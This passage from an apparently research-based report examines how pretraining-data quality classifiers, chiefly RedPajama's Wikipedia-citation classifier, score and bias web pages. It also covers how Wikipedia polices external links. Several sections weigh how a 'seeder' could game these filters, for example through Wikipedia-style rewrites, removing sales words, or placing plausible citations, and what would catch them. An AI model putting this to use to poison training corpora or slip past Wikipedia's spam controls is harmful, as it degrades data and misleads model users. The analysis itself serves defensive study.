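With one negative in ten mislabeled, a page that should have scored 0.99 scores 0.90, and a page that should have scored 0.25 scores 0.26. The mislabeling lowers high scores and hardly changes low ones, but the pages stay in the same order because the expression always rises with *r*. A developer who keeps a fixed amount of the highest-scoring text would therefore end up with the same pages.

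Good pages that nobody has cited have a similar effect, and there must be many more of them. If a fifth of the random sample read exactly like cited pages, no page could score above 0.83. Real training won't match this calculation exactly, because the classifier has to estimate thousands of weights from a limited sample, and mislabeled pages add noise to the weights of rare words.

### Traces of the extraction software

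Differences in how developers prepare the two sets can do more damage, because they can change the order of the pages. A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, and a program called an extractor pulls out the readable text. Extractors differ a great deal in what they keep. Li and colleagues compared three sources of extracted text on about 900,000 pages. Common Crawl's text files averaged 6,580 characters per page, while a tool called resiliparse averaged 3,227 and a stricter one called trafilatura averaged 2,901. The extra text in Common Crawl's files included many navigation bars, copyright statements and other stock notices.

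In one example, a 1990 New York Times list of flea markets, resiliparse kept a notice about how the newspaper had digitized its archive. Trafilatura dropped the notice but kept two prompts to continue reading.

If a developer extracted the cited pages with one tool and the random pages with another, the classifier would partly learn to recognize the tools from words that only one of them leaves behind. Li and colleagues took their negative examples from text extracted with trafilatura. They hypothesized that this helped, since leftover boilerplate could lead the classifier to rely on "spurious" features. When they used Wikipedia articles as positive examples, they also deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them appears in 90 percent of the articles and a classifier could have done well by checking for a heading.

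RedPajama's classifier was vulnerable to this problem. Weber and colleagues crawled the cited pages themselves and do not name their extractor, while the corpus used Common Crawl's text files, according to Li and colleagues. If their extractor was stricter than Common Crawl's, words such as "login" and "copyright" would have received negative weights partly because it had removed them from the cited pages. The CCNet cleaning probably reduced the difference, but nobody outside the project can tell by how much.

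Menu text can lower a page's score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the words of an article average +1, so that the article alone scores 0.73. If the crawled page also contains an equal amount of menu text that averages −1.5, the page scores 0.44. Most crawled pages have some text of this kind. A threshold chosen to yield a certain amount of text compensates for what the pages have in common, but not for differences between sites. A page containing only an article would rank above a newspaper page with long menus, even if the newspaper's article were better. A seeder who controls the whole page could benefit from this without changing the article.

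Differences in crawl date could leave similar traces. The team crawled the cited pages in 2023, and if the random pages came from older crawls, the classifier would treat words for recent events as signs of a cited page.

### Cut-offs and sampling

Once pages are scored, a cutoff determines which ones are kept. RedPajama-V1 kept every page at or above a fixed score. Li and colleagues kept the top 10 percent, so whether a page was kept depended on how the rest of the crawl scored. Adding many new pages that resembled the positive set would raise the score a page needed to be kept.

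They also tried keeping the top 15 and 20 percent, and stricter cuts produced better models. On their main test, where 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect, the models scored 41.0 with the top 10 percent, 39.8 with the top 15 and 38.7 with the top 20. Their positive examples were instructions and Reddit explanations, so the result may not hold when the positive examples are cited pages. They also needed only 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion, so even a tenth of the pool was more than enough. A developer who needs trillions of tokens may have to accept lower-scoring pages or repeat the good ones.

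GPT-3's filter instead kept each page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which rises with the page's score *s*. The table applies both rules to the invented sentences. OpenAI chose the exponent for a different classifier, so only the general pattern in the table is informative.

| Sentence | Score | Cut-off at 0.25 | Chance of being kept under GPT-3's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court ruled | 0.76 | Kept | 14% |
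| Buy the court shoes now | 0.36 | Kept | 1.2% |
| Buy the shoes now | 0.24 | Dropped | 0.6% |

The cut-off puts the news sentence and the advertisement for court shoes in the same group but separates two nearly identical advertisements. Sampling gives the advertisements similar, small chances of being kept and the news sentence a much higher one. It also discards most of the news, so it is practical only with a very large crawl.

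If a seeder's influence on the classifier raised a page's score by 0.01, the rise would matter under a cut-off at 0.25 only if the page had scored between 0.24 and 0.25. Under GPT-3's rule, the same rise would increase any page's chance of being kept by about 5 to 9 percent of its previous value. The effect on one page is negligible, but a seeder with 100,000 pages could expect slightly more of them to enter the corpus.

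RedPajama-V2 includes another kind of score, which is suited to sampling. Together AI describes it as the logarithm of the ratio between a page's probability under a simple word model of a good collection and its probability under one of ordinary crawled text. Unlike fastText's score, it adds up over the words of a page instead of averaging them, so a long page can score much higher than a short one in the same style. Using Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit as the good collection, Weber and colleagues found no significant difference between filtering with these scores and filtering with fastText. In the closest comparison, both models averaged 35.9 percent on the benchmarks. The models had only 468 million parameters, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the methods.

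## What the filter keeps, and whether it improves models

A page's words depend on its subject as well as how carefully it was written, so a classifier that scores words may sort pages by topic more than by quality. Lucy and colleagues tested this by identifying who runs 10.3 million websites and checking whose pages each filter would keep.

### Whose pages score well

They searched 24 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 for English-language sites with an "about" page. From each site they took the about page, which described the owner, and one random page, which the filters scored. They sorted the sites into 50 topics of broadly similar size and named each topic after its most characteristic words. They also trained a language model to identify the roles that individuals gave themselves, and studied the 780 roles that appeared at least a thousand times.

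They then ran ten filters on the random pages, four to identify English and six to judge quality. One of the quality filters was a rebuilt Wikipedia-reference classifier. Its positive examples were about 300 million tokens of pages that English Wikipedia cites, which Barham and colleagues had extracted for the first version of MegaWika. Its negative examples were a similar amount of text from a 2019 Common Crawl release. The classifier was a logistic regression like GPT-3's, not a fastText model like RedPajama's, so its results are only a guide to what RedPajama's filter did. The two sets were also prepared differently, and the classifier may have picked up on some of those differences.

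Lucy and colleagues tried a strict cut, which kept only the top-scoring 10 percent of pages, and a lenient one, which discarded only the bottom 10 percent. The strict cut kept 28 percent of the pages in the topic "news, media", compared with the roughly 10 percent it would have kept if topic made no difference. Six topics (news, clubs, music, film, research and local communities) made up about 12 percent of all pages and 27 percent of those the strict cut kept.

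The lenient cut should likewise have discarded about 10 percent of each topic. But it discarded 21 percent of the topic "blog, like", which appears to be mostly personal blogs. It also discarded 20 percent of furniture and jewelry pages, 19 percent of pages about homes, 19 percent of women's fashion and 18 percent of cleaning and repair services.

The filter is similarly skewed by occupation. The strict cut kept 32 percent of pages from sites whose owners called themselves correspondents, and about 30 percent for mayors, historians, bandleaders and sopranos. The lenient cut discarded 25 percent of quilters' pages, 24 percent of home inspectors' and crafters', and 21 percent of those by people who called themselves "mommy". The data included about 1,300 quilters, so chance would move their figure by only about one percentage point.

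Some of these differences may reflect real differences in the text. A furniture shop's page may be little more than a list of products, and a language model probably learns less from that than from a news report. But quilters and knitters often write at length about what they do, and the classifier learned only that quilting words are rarer on cited pages than on ordinary ones. Nothing in its training distinguishes a good page about quilting from a bad one.

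Another of their results supports this reading. In occupations that a filter already scored highly, such as historian, pages with more of the occupation's own vocabulary scored higher still. In the lowest-scoring occupations, such as quilter, such vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score further.

They also compared scores with survey ratings of occupational prestige. The Wikipedia-reference classifier's scores had a weak but statistically significant correlation with prestige (0.17), slightly below the 0.22 to 0.23 of the other four model-based quality filters. The classifier's correlation with salary was not significant. Status therefore explains little of why the filter favors some occupations, and topic explains more.

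### Organizations and individuals

Nearly every filter scored individuals' pages higher than organizations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organizations can usually afford editors. For example, a classifier like GPT-3's kept 15 percent of individuals' pages under the strict cut and 8 percent of organizations'. This is partly because organizations run most of the sites in low-scoring topics such as online shopping, but individuals usually scored higher even within the same topic.

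The Wikipedia-reference classifier gave individuals' pages significantly higher scores than organizations' pages in only 32 percent of the topics, while each of the other eight model-based filters did so in at least 60 percent. Under the strict cut, it kept 11 percent of individuals' pages and 10 percent of organizations'.

Lucy and colleagues don't explain the exception. A likely cause is that Wikipedia editors cite many newspapers, universities and official sites but comparatively few personal blogs, so the positive set contains a lot of institutional prose. If so, this filter removes less of the text that a company or campaign group publishes under its own name than GPT-3's filter does.

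### Cited pages compared with Wikipedia's own articles

Lucy and colleagues trained another classifier on Wikipedia's own articles. Both it and the Wikipedia-reference classifier give high scores to music, film and research, but they score news differently.

| Topic | Kept by the classifier trained on cited pages | Kept by the classifier trained on articles |
|---|---|---|
| News, media | 28% | 17% |
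| Club, members | 23% | 17% |
| Music, band | 23% | 21% |
| Film, production | 23% | 25% |
| Research, university | 22% | 26% |
| Community, local | 20% | 14% |

The article classifier also kept 21 percent of art pages and 18 percent of legal pages, and neither topic is among the ten that the Wikipedia-reference classifier kept most often. The article classifier's highest-scoring roles were laureate, soprano, conductor and composer, the kind of people who have Wikipedia biographies. The Wikipedia-reference classifier gave its highest scores to correspondents, who write the reports that such biographies cite. Lucy and colleagues also found high scores for news in the classifiers trained wholly or partly on pages linked on Reddit.

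The two classifiers also differ in which topics they remove most. "Blog, like" had the highest removal rate under the Wikipedia-reference classifier but was not among the ten most-removed topics under the article classifier. A seeder who writes in the first person about daily life would therefore do worse under a filter trained on pages Wikipedia cites than under one trained on its articles.

### African American Language

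A page's words depend on its writer's dialect as well as its topic. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, in 12 open pretraining corpora. They also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in text from social media or song lyrics. This finding is about filters in general, not the Wikipedia-reference classifier in particular.

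Their counts by corpus are more directly relevant. They classified 0.18 percent of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-V2, which is almost unfiltered, and 0.007 percent in RedPajama-V1, which went through the Wikipedia-reference classifier. The drop between the two looks large.

The classifier may not be responsible for all of it. RedPajama-V1 had also excluded CCNet's tail, where chatty comments tend to end up. The detector is also unreliable. When speakers of African American Language checked a sample from C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl, they found features of the language in fewer than half of the documents the detector had flagged. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter might reasonably remove.

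Deas and colleagues' count for RedPajama-V1 also seems to conflict with their count for C4. They found about 281,000 African American Language documents in C4 but only about 63,000 in RedPajama-V1, which includes C4. Unless their copy of RedPajama-V1 left out most of C4, one of the two counts must be wrong. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its reported size is unreliable.

### Whether the filtered text trains better models

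A developer may accept a tilt toward news and universities if the resulting model is better. Weber and colleagues trained many small models of 468 million parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from a different dataset or filter, and averaged each model's scores on ten benchmarks. The model trained on RedPajama-V1's web pages, which had passed the Wikipedia-reference classifier, averaged 35.6. The model trained on one unfiltered crawl from RedPajama-V2 averaged 36.4. The best average, 37.9, went to RefinedWeb, an open corpus filtered with simple rules and no quality classifier.

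| Training text | Average on ten tests | HellaSwag | PIQA | SciQ | Perplexity on the Pile | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 37.9 | 31.6 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 19.1 | 32.8 |
| RedPajama-V2, one crawl, unfiltered | 36.4 | 31.5 | 61.6 | 53.0 | 19.7 | 31.1 |
| RedPajama-V2, nine crawls, custom rules and Wikipedia-reference classifier | 35.8 | 30.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 18.5 | 39.7 |
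| RedPajama-V1 web pages | 35.6 | 29.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 18.7 | 31.5 |

The models trained on filtered pages did slightly worse in the table, but the filter may not be the cause, because no two rows differ only in the classifier. RedPajama-V1's pages come from five crawls spread over five years, without CCNet's tail and with some duplicates removed. The unfiltered pages come from a single 2023 crawl. RefinedWeb used a different text extraction tool and its own rules.

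The averages are also noisy. RefinedWeb beat the unfiltered crawl by 1.5 points, but about three quarters of that lead came from one test of biomedical questions. Scores on that test ranged from 36 to 53 across the 19 datasets. On a test of academic knowledge where guessing scores 25, every model scored between 24 and 27. A difference of 0.8 points between two such models is weak evidence that one is better.

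The perplexity results are better for the filter. These are the finished models' perplexities on text they hadn't seen, and lower is better. On text from the Pile, the two lowest figures, 18.5 and 18.7, came from models trained on pages that had passed the Wikipedia-reference classifier. On Paloma, a collection of texts from many domains, the unfiltered crawl did best at 31.1, followed by RedPajama-V1 at 31.5. Weber and colleagues point out that Paloma includes text from RedPajama-V1, which could explain RedPajama-V1's result. The measure also seems fragile. When they removed only exact duplicates from the unfiltered crawl, perplexity on Paloma rose from 31.1 to 39.9, while the benchmark average barely changed.

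The individual tests are more informative than the average. Three of the 19 datasets used the Wikipedia-reference classifier, and the models trained on them had the three lowest scores on both HellaSwag and PIQA. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most likely continuation of a scene, often from a video caption, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same models came first, third and fifth.

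This is roughly what we would expect from the website study. The rebuilt classifier gave high scores to pages about research and low scores to pages about homes, furniture, crafts and repairs, where a model might learn how people handle physical objects. Two of the three datasets also used the same custom rules on word counts and line length, so the classifier may not be the only cause, but the pattern held at a larger scale.

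That test used models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens. The model trained on data filtered with the Wikipedia-reference classifier and a standard set of rules averaged 50.0, against 52.0 for a model trained on RefinedWeb. It scored 47.4 on HellaSwag and 67.4 on PIQA, while the RefinedWeb model scored 55.8 and 73.8. A third model, whose filter was trained on Wikipedia articles, books and Reddit-linked pages, averaged only 47.9 but beat the Wikipedia-reference model on HellaSwag (53.1) and PIQA (71.3).

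The two-point difference in favor of cited pages comes entirely from CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, where the two filtered models scored 43.7 and 22.1. Without CoQA, their averages are 50.7 and 50.8. The models also used different rules, and Weber and colleagues attribute the gap to the rules.

### A cleaner comparison without cited pages

To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues changed only the positive set and left everything else the same, including the share of pages kept. Instructions and Reddit explanations beat every alternative. With them, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 on the main tests, compared with 37.5 for a mixture like GPT-3's, 35.7 for Wikipedia articles alone and 34.7 for pages that Reddit users had linked to.

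Cited pages were not among these four positive sets, so the comparison can't show how they would have done. The Reddit-linked set is the most similar, since it also consists of pages that a community chose to link to, and it came last. RefinedWeb, which used no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, above both the Reddit-linked set and the Wikipedia articles. But redditors share links for entertainment as well as information, while Wikipedia's editors mostly use links to support a statement, so the Reddit-linked set's result may not apply to cited pages.

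In their tests of existing corpora, models of 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.0 when trained on RedPajama's web pages, 23.7 on C4 and 25.1 on RefinedWeb. RedPajama and C4 both use Common Crawl's text files. In a separate test, those files scored more than three points below text that a better tool had extracted from the same kind of pages, a gap larger than RedPajama's whole deficit against RefinedWeb. RedPajama's lower score is therefore not good evidence against its Wikipedia-reference classifier, which may have made up some of the loss or may have done nothing.

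Li and colleagues also found evidence that tests on small models are somewhat informative. They compared ten ways of choosing data at several model sizes, and the scores of models with 412 million parameters correlated with those of 7-billion-parameter models at 0.84. Tests on small models can therefore distinguish a very good dataset from a poor one, but they probably can't settle a one-point difference.

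They also report that human judgments of quality had only limited value for finding good training data. A Wikipedia citation is also a human judgment, but the editor who adds it judges whether the page supports a sentence, not whether a language model would learn from it. The best positive set in their experiment was the one most like the tests' task of answering questions, an advantage that cited news reports don't have.

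### Changing the style and keeping the content

The studies so far compare pages that differ in both subject and style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to separate the two by having the language model Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 pages, drawn at random from FineWeb, in the style of Wikipedia.

They tested three classifiers that are newer and larger than a fastText model: the one behind FineWeb-Edu and two from NVIDIA's work on Nemotron-CC. All three build on the same 110-million-parameter neural network, which takes in up to 512 tokens at once and can use word order and context. The classifiers are trained to reproduce a language model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

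| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, while its main text gives 6. FineWeb-Edu's average score moved least of the three, but it did worst at a stricter threshold of 4, letting through about 1 percent of the rewritten pages it should have stopped. Most rewritten pages still failed at either threshold. For a seeder, a Wikipedia-style rewrite would turn roughly one page in fifteen or twenty from a reject into a pass, which matters mainly to someone who publishes in bulk.

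Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher in every area, but scores still depended strongly on subject. Science pages scored among the highest before rewriting, and a threshold of 3 or 4 would leave some subjects heavily overrepresented.

Some of the fault appears to lie in the ratings used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the language model. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The sample came from the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so this gap is not an estimate of how much the model overrates ordinary pages.

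The main result calls for caution because the experiment relies on the language model to have kept the information unchanged, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some of the rewrites must contain errors. A rewrite can also improve a page. If the original contained leftover menu text or buried its point under small talk, a clear summary may be more educational, and a higher score would then be correct. Earlier projects had used Wikipedia-style paraphrases to improve weak training text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so their results don't show whether the extra pages would have done harm.

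The design also has no second style for comparison. A rewrite in a newspaper's style might have raised the scores just as much. In that case the classifiers would be responding to a language model's smooth prose rather than to Wikipedia's style in particular. That would make things easier for a seeder, who could use any chatbot's default style.

### Whether other classifiers share the weakness

The experiment's three classifiers learned from different language models' ratings, but they share the same underlying network, so they are not independent tests. A classifier built on another network might respond less to style. The experiment also did not include the fastText classifiers behind DCLM and Olmo 3. Because of the positive examples those classifiers were trained on, a seeder would probably gain more by imitating a helpful chatbot answer than an encyclopedia.

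A rewrite would affect the score from RedPajama's Wikipedia-reference classifier differently. The classifier looks at single words, so new headings and a better order of paragraphs wouldn't change the score unless they brought in new words. Removing words can raise the score, though. With the invented weights from the worked example, "Buy the shoes now" scored 0.24 and just failed, but without the sales words it becomes "the shoes", which scores 0.32 and passes.

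A faithful rewrite still keeps the page's topic, though. Lucy and colleagues found that many topics affected quality scores more than any other trait they compared, including page length, region and whether an individual or an organization ran the site. If a seeder rewrites a page about quilting in the style of an encyclopedia, the quilting words will remain, and they may well lower the score more than the chatty words did. This would be easy to check, since RedPajama's classifier is free to download and could score the same kind of before-and-after pairs.

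## Wikipedia's rules for links and how they are enforced

A seeder can rewrite a page at will but still needs a Wikipedia article to link to it. Almost anyone can add or delete such a link. Volunteers decide which links stay, under guidelines they wrote, and the site's software blocks some links before they reach an article.

### What an editor may link to

Wikipedia has separate rules for citations and for links to further reading. Under its external links guideline, editors must be able to justify each further-reading link they add, and the "External links" section should not become a comprehensive list of pages on the topic. An editor might link to an archive of interviews, or to a table of sports results too detailed for the article. Editors should normally avoid linking to pages that exist mainly to sell something, and to most personal blogs and fan sites.

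That guideline mostly leaves citations of reliable sources to other rules, chiefly the verifiability policy. According to The Signpost (2008), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write about their own project, the main requirement is to cite a reliable, published source for every quotation and for any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The rules are strictest for claims about living people, and editors should immediately delete contentious ones that are poorly sourced.

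Under the reliable sources guideline, editors look for publishers with a reputation for checking facts, and they judge a source against the statement it supports. A local newspaper may be a good source for a council election result but a poor one for a drug's side effects. The same page can therefore be acceptable in one article and unacceptable in another, a difference the training label does not record.

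Editors may also cite printed books and paywalled articles. The policy requires that someone could check the source, even if doing so costs money or means a trip to a library. A crawler can't access most of these sources.

### Proper links to poor pages

Some of the worst training examples come from links that follow Wikipedia's rules. The rules allow a link to an organization's official site, such as a flat-earth society's home page, even if the site is promotional, badly written or wrong.

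Editors can also cite a weak source for facts about itself. For example, a homeopathic remedy maker's "About us" page is an acceptable citation for the year the company started trading. The claim must not be unduly self-serving or concern other people, and an article can't rest mainly on such sources. An article about a tabloid's disputed headline may also cite the story that ran under it, since there is no better source for what the newspaper printed.

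Stricter enforcement would leave these pages in the positive set. Any organization with its own Wikipedia article also gets an uncontroversial link to its site under the rules. But a seeder can't simply create such an article, since editors expect its subject to have received substantial coverage from independent sources. A new campaign group without press coverage would have to be cited in an article about something else.

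### Citing your own work

A citation looks the same whether an editor added it to support the article or to advertise the source. Mabeenot (2011), in *Earn $$$ free pharm4cy WORK FROM HOME replica watches ViAgRa!!!*, profiled WikiProject Spam, a group of volunteers who look for advertisements posing as articles, link spam, and references that mainly promote their author or the work cited.

Such references are citation spam. Wikipedia's spam guideline describes the typical pattern, in which one contributor adds the same source to many articles without improving their content. A single relevant reference doesn't fit that pattern, and other editors may have no way to tell why someone added it.

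The conflict-of-interest guideline covers people who write about themselves, their employers or their clients. They should disclose the connection, and the guideline strongly discourages them from editing the affected articles directly. Instead, they can propose a change on the article's talk page and let an editor with no stake in it decide. Wikimedia's terms of use also oblige paid contributors to disclose who is paying them. (Wikimedia is the family of projects that includes Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation is the nonprofit that hosts them.)

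Experts may cite their own publications, provided that the citations are relevant and they don't overdo it. Some publishers encourage this. *Can I add citations to wikipedia?*, a help page from the academic publisher Ubiquity, advises authors to find articles directly relevant to their work and add citations where, for example, another editor has marked a statement "citation needed". It also cautions that editors could remove additions that involve a conflict of interest.

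A seeder could follow the same advice. An accurate, relevant page may be a good source for a claim marked "citation needed", whatever its author hopes a language model will learn from it. The seeder would get into trouble for hiding a paid connection or repeatedly adding the same site.

### The nofollow tag

People were adding links to Wikipedia to raise pages in search results long before anyone used those links to train language models. Search engines treat a link partly as an endorsement of the page it points to. In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN announced a countermeasure called the nofollow tag, a marker in a link's HTML that means search engines should give the linked page no credit for that link.

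MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, soon added the nofollow tag to external links by default. The Signpost's *Wikipedia modifies handling of "nofollow" tag* (2007) reports that nearly all language editions kept the default, but the English edition switched it off after a long discussion in which Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, supported removing the tag. In 2006 the English edition applied it everywhere except in encyclopedia articles. Wales then changed his mind and asked for it in articles too, and the change took effect in January 2007. (Mabeenot dates it to February, but The Signpost had already reported it on January 22.) Brion Vibber, the chief technical officer, mentioned reports that people were adding links to help sites in a search-ranking contest.

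Critics objected that useful sites would lose credit they deserved. Philipp Lenssen thought the move unfair to the sites that Wikipedia relies on, and suggested removing the tag from links that had stayed long enough for editors to review them. Google's Matt Cutts, a specialist in link spam, called the decision "the right call". In March 2020 Google relaxed its policy and began treating the tag as a hint that it may disregard.

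The tag doesn't affect a pipeline that extracts links from the snapshots to use as training labels, because the snapshots hold articles' source text and MediaWiki adds the tag when it turns that text into a web page. When the tag was new, MediaWiki developer Tim Starling pointed out a similar gap: some sites that copy Wikipedia's articles probably wouldn't use the tag, so spammers might still gain something from links on Wikipedia (The Signpost, *Nofollow tag*, 2005).

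A training label restores only some of the old reward, and it benefits different people. Search credit raised the rank of the linked site, whereas a label favors similar pages on any site, including a competitor's. A label is therefore of little use to a shop that wants customers, but it could be useful to a seeder.

### What happens when an editor saves a link

The main automatic check is a MediaWiki extension called SpamBlacklist, which has run on Wikimedia's sites since December 2004. According to MediaWiki's documentation, the software combines a global blacklist, which all Wikimedia projects share, with the project's local list. If an editor tries to add a link that matches an entry on either list, the software shows an error message and does not save the edit.

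An entry is a pattern that can match many addresses. In the documented form, any letters, digits, hyphens or dots may come before the entry, so an entry for cheapshoes.example would block www.cheapshoes.example and every other subdomain. It would also block bestcheapshoes.example, a different site, unless the administrator who wrote it marked where the name must begin. An entry with only the word "viagra" would block every site with that word in its name, but not a newspaper report whose address contains the word only after the site's name.

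Each project also has a whitelist. The software ignores a blacklist match if the address also matches the whitelist, so editors can link to one useful page on an otherwise blocked site.

The global list does most of the blocking, according to MediaWiki's sample text for the error message. The documentation doesn't give the number of entries on the list, but it is long enough that old versions of the software could fail to load it.

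Since 2023, projects have also had a simpler tool that blocks whole domains. It came out of a Wikimedia hackathon that year, according to *Special:BlockedExternalDomains should make use of Community Configuration*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker. Each project keeps its own list of blocked domains. Wikimedia's published code rejects any edit that adds a link to one of them and logs the editor's name, the page and the domain. Developers intended the tool to replace SpamBlacklist once it could do everything the older extension does, according to another Phabricator task. The task of moving SpamBlacklist's functions elsewhere and retiring it was still open on Phabricator in March 2026, so both systems remain relevant.

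These checks apply when an editor adds a link. If administrators block a site, existing links to it stay in articles until someone removes them.

Wikipedia's spam blacklist guideline also exempts most addresses that readers can't click. An editor can make an address unclickable by putting it inside "nowiki" markers, which make the software display text literally. A pipeline that collected every string in a snapshot that looks like a web address would also pick these up, though there are probably few of them.

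A more important limit is that the blacklist blocks addresses rather than the text the classifier learns from. A seeder whose link is blocked sees an error message immediately and can publish the same text on a new domain. If a link to the new domain survives, the text is just as effective as a positive example.

### How a site gets onto the blacklist and off it

The blacklist is meant for persistent abuse. Under its guideline, listing is a last resort against spammers, and editors should consider milder measures first. If someone keeps adding a link to one article, an administrator can protect that article from editing. If one account is responsible, an administrator can block it after appropriate warnings. If a few people are involved, a short block may give others time to talk to them.

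If these measures seem inadequate, any editor can propose a listing on the blacklist's talk page. It should include compelling evidence, preferably links to the edits that added the site. Administrators make the change. Only trusted administrators can edit the global list, and MediaWiki's documentation describes it as comparatively conservative because it has to work for many projects with many thousands of links.

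To remove a site from the list, someone has to give equally compelling evidence that the reason for blocking it no longer applies. The guideline gives two examples: a hijacked domain that has returned to its rightful owner and a site that has cleaned up its copyright violations. An editor who needs only one page can instead request a whitelist entry for it and leave the rest of the site blocked.

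This procedure works best against seeders who place many links, because someone who adds one plausible reference and stops leaves almost no evidence of a campaign. It depends on how people used a site's links, not on who owns the site, so in principle someone could spam links to a rival's site in the hope that administrators would block it.

Some blacklist entries are there for reasons other than spam. The list includes link-shortening services, because a shortened address would hide the real destination from the check, and sites that people repeatedly linked to for shock value.

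### Filters, bots and patrollers

Edit filters can check more than a link's address, including the words added, the page and the age of the account. Depending on its settings, a filter can record the edit, warn the editor or refuse the save. For instance, a filter could catch new accounts that add the same phrase and a link to many articles, even if each link goes to a different domain.

Most projects write their own filters, but some filters run across projects. According to Wikimedia's *Global AbuseFilter*, from 2014 to 2023 these global filters ran only on small and medium projects and on large ones that chose to join. Since July 2023 they have run on every project that has not opted out. Stewards (volunteers with powers across all projects) and administrators of Meta-Wiki (the site where the projects coordinate) can write global filters.

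An edit that passes these checks normally appears in the article immediately, without approval from another person. On English Wikipedia, a bot called XLinkBot then undoes some link additions by new or unregistered users when the links are of a kind that editors usually reject. Another bot, COIBot, compares each account's name with the domains it links to and compiles reports for volunteers. An account called AcmeShoes that adds links to Acme's website would be easy to detect this way, but a seeder with an unrelated username would not.

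People review the links that automated checks let through. Some volunteers watch the public list of recent changes, and many editors keep watchlists that show them every change to articles they care about. Readers can also delete a footnote that leads to an advertisement. These reviewers can consider things that no pattern captures, such as whether the source supports the sentence, but how closely anyone looks depends heavily on the article. Many readers will see a new reference in the article on a sitting president within minutes, but one in the article on an obscure beetle may go unchecked.

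The Signpost concluded in 2005 that Wikipedia's measures generally kept link spam from staying on the site for long. Wikipedia was much smaller then, and the report was about link spam rather than promotional citations. The Signpost also reported that spam was a serious problem on other language editions, particularly those with little activity. That matters less for the recipes here because RedPajama's classifier learned only from links on English Wikipedia.

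### Deprecated sources

Wikipedia has a separate procedure for publications that its editors do not trust. The editors discuss a publication openly, and if they agree that it is unreliable in nearly all circumstances, they add it to the list of deprecated sources. The British newspaper the Daily Mail was the first publication they deprecated, in 2017. The list also includes RT, the Russian state outlet.

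Deprecation is weaker than blacklisting. An edit filter may warn someone who tries to cite a deprecated source, but they can usually save the citation anyway. Editors are supposed to review existing citations case by case, since some are legitimate. An article about the Daily Mail, for example, can still cite the newspaper for what it said about itself.

| List | Usual reason for inclusion | Effect on a new link | Effect on existing links |
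|---|---|---|---|
| Global spam blacklist | Link spam across Wikimedia projects | Software refuses the edit unless a local whitelist allows the link | None until someone removes them |
| English Wikipedia's blacklist and blocked domains | Persistent abuse on English Wikipedia | Software refuses the edit there | None until someone removes them |
| Deprecated sources | Unreliable content | Editor may see a warning | None until someone reviews them |

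The lists overlap. The blacklist guideline mentions sites that administrators added after editors reached a separate consensus, and a footnote points to some of the discussions. One was about deprecating fake-news and disinformation sites, and another was titled "ancient-origins.net is surely an unreliable source". A blacklist entry is usually evidence of abusive linking, but in some cases editors objected to the site's content.

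Neither list shows how well a site is written. A blacklisted shop may have careful product descriptions, and a deprecated newspaper may have fluent, professional prose.

A site's absence from both lists means even less. Administrators blacklist a site after someone reports abuse, and editors deprecate a publication after enough people have argued about it. A site registered last month will be on neither list, and neither will most of the web. Removal from the blacklist also means little, since it shows only that the reason for blocking the site no longer applies.

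## Citation spam and organised link placement on record

Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so researchers can partly measure how well volunteers and software catch bad links. The most detailed measurements come from a University of Pennsylvania group that included Andrew West. They date from 2010 and 2011, when the web held far less machine-written text, and are a better guide to the spam of that time than to what a seeder would produce today.

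### How the researchers identified spam

West, Agrawal and colleagues (2011), in *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments*, recorded 238,371 links that people added to English Wikipedia's articles during parts of February and March 2011. They counted any link that broke Wikipedia's rules as spam, even if the person who added it meant well. To find examples, they used links that trusted editors had removed with "rollback", a button that undoes an edit quickly and is meant only for blatantly unproductive edits. Of the 188,210 links that led to ordinary web pages, trusted editors rolled back 2,865, or 1.5 percent.

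An editor may roll back an edit for reasons unrelated to its link, such as an insult in the same paragraph. The researchers therefore kept only edits that added one link and changed nothing else except the words around it. They also excluded edits that bots had made or undone. This left 1,095 spam links. For comparison, they took 4,867 good links, under the same restrictions, from editors who had the rollback button. Only one of the 1,095 spam links came from such an editor, which suggests that it was reasonable to assume these editors add good links.

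The labels are probably accurate, but the spam set includes only promotional links that editors noticed and removed with rollback. The 1.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of new links that were bad, and the researchers say their collection does not measure how common spam is.

Only 8.3 percent of the spam links, or about 90, were formatted as Wikipedia citations, compared with 53.9 percent of the good links. The typical spam link appeared about three quarters of the way through an article, while the typical good link appeared before the middle. More than a third of the spam links pointed to a whole site or section instead of a particular page, compared with 6 percent of the good links.

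The study is mostly about people who added a site's address near the end of an article, which is not how someone would place a plausible reference. Few spammers may have used footnotes in 2011, but editors may also have caught fewer of those who did. Data on caught spam alone can't separate these explanations.

### How well the detector worked

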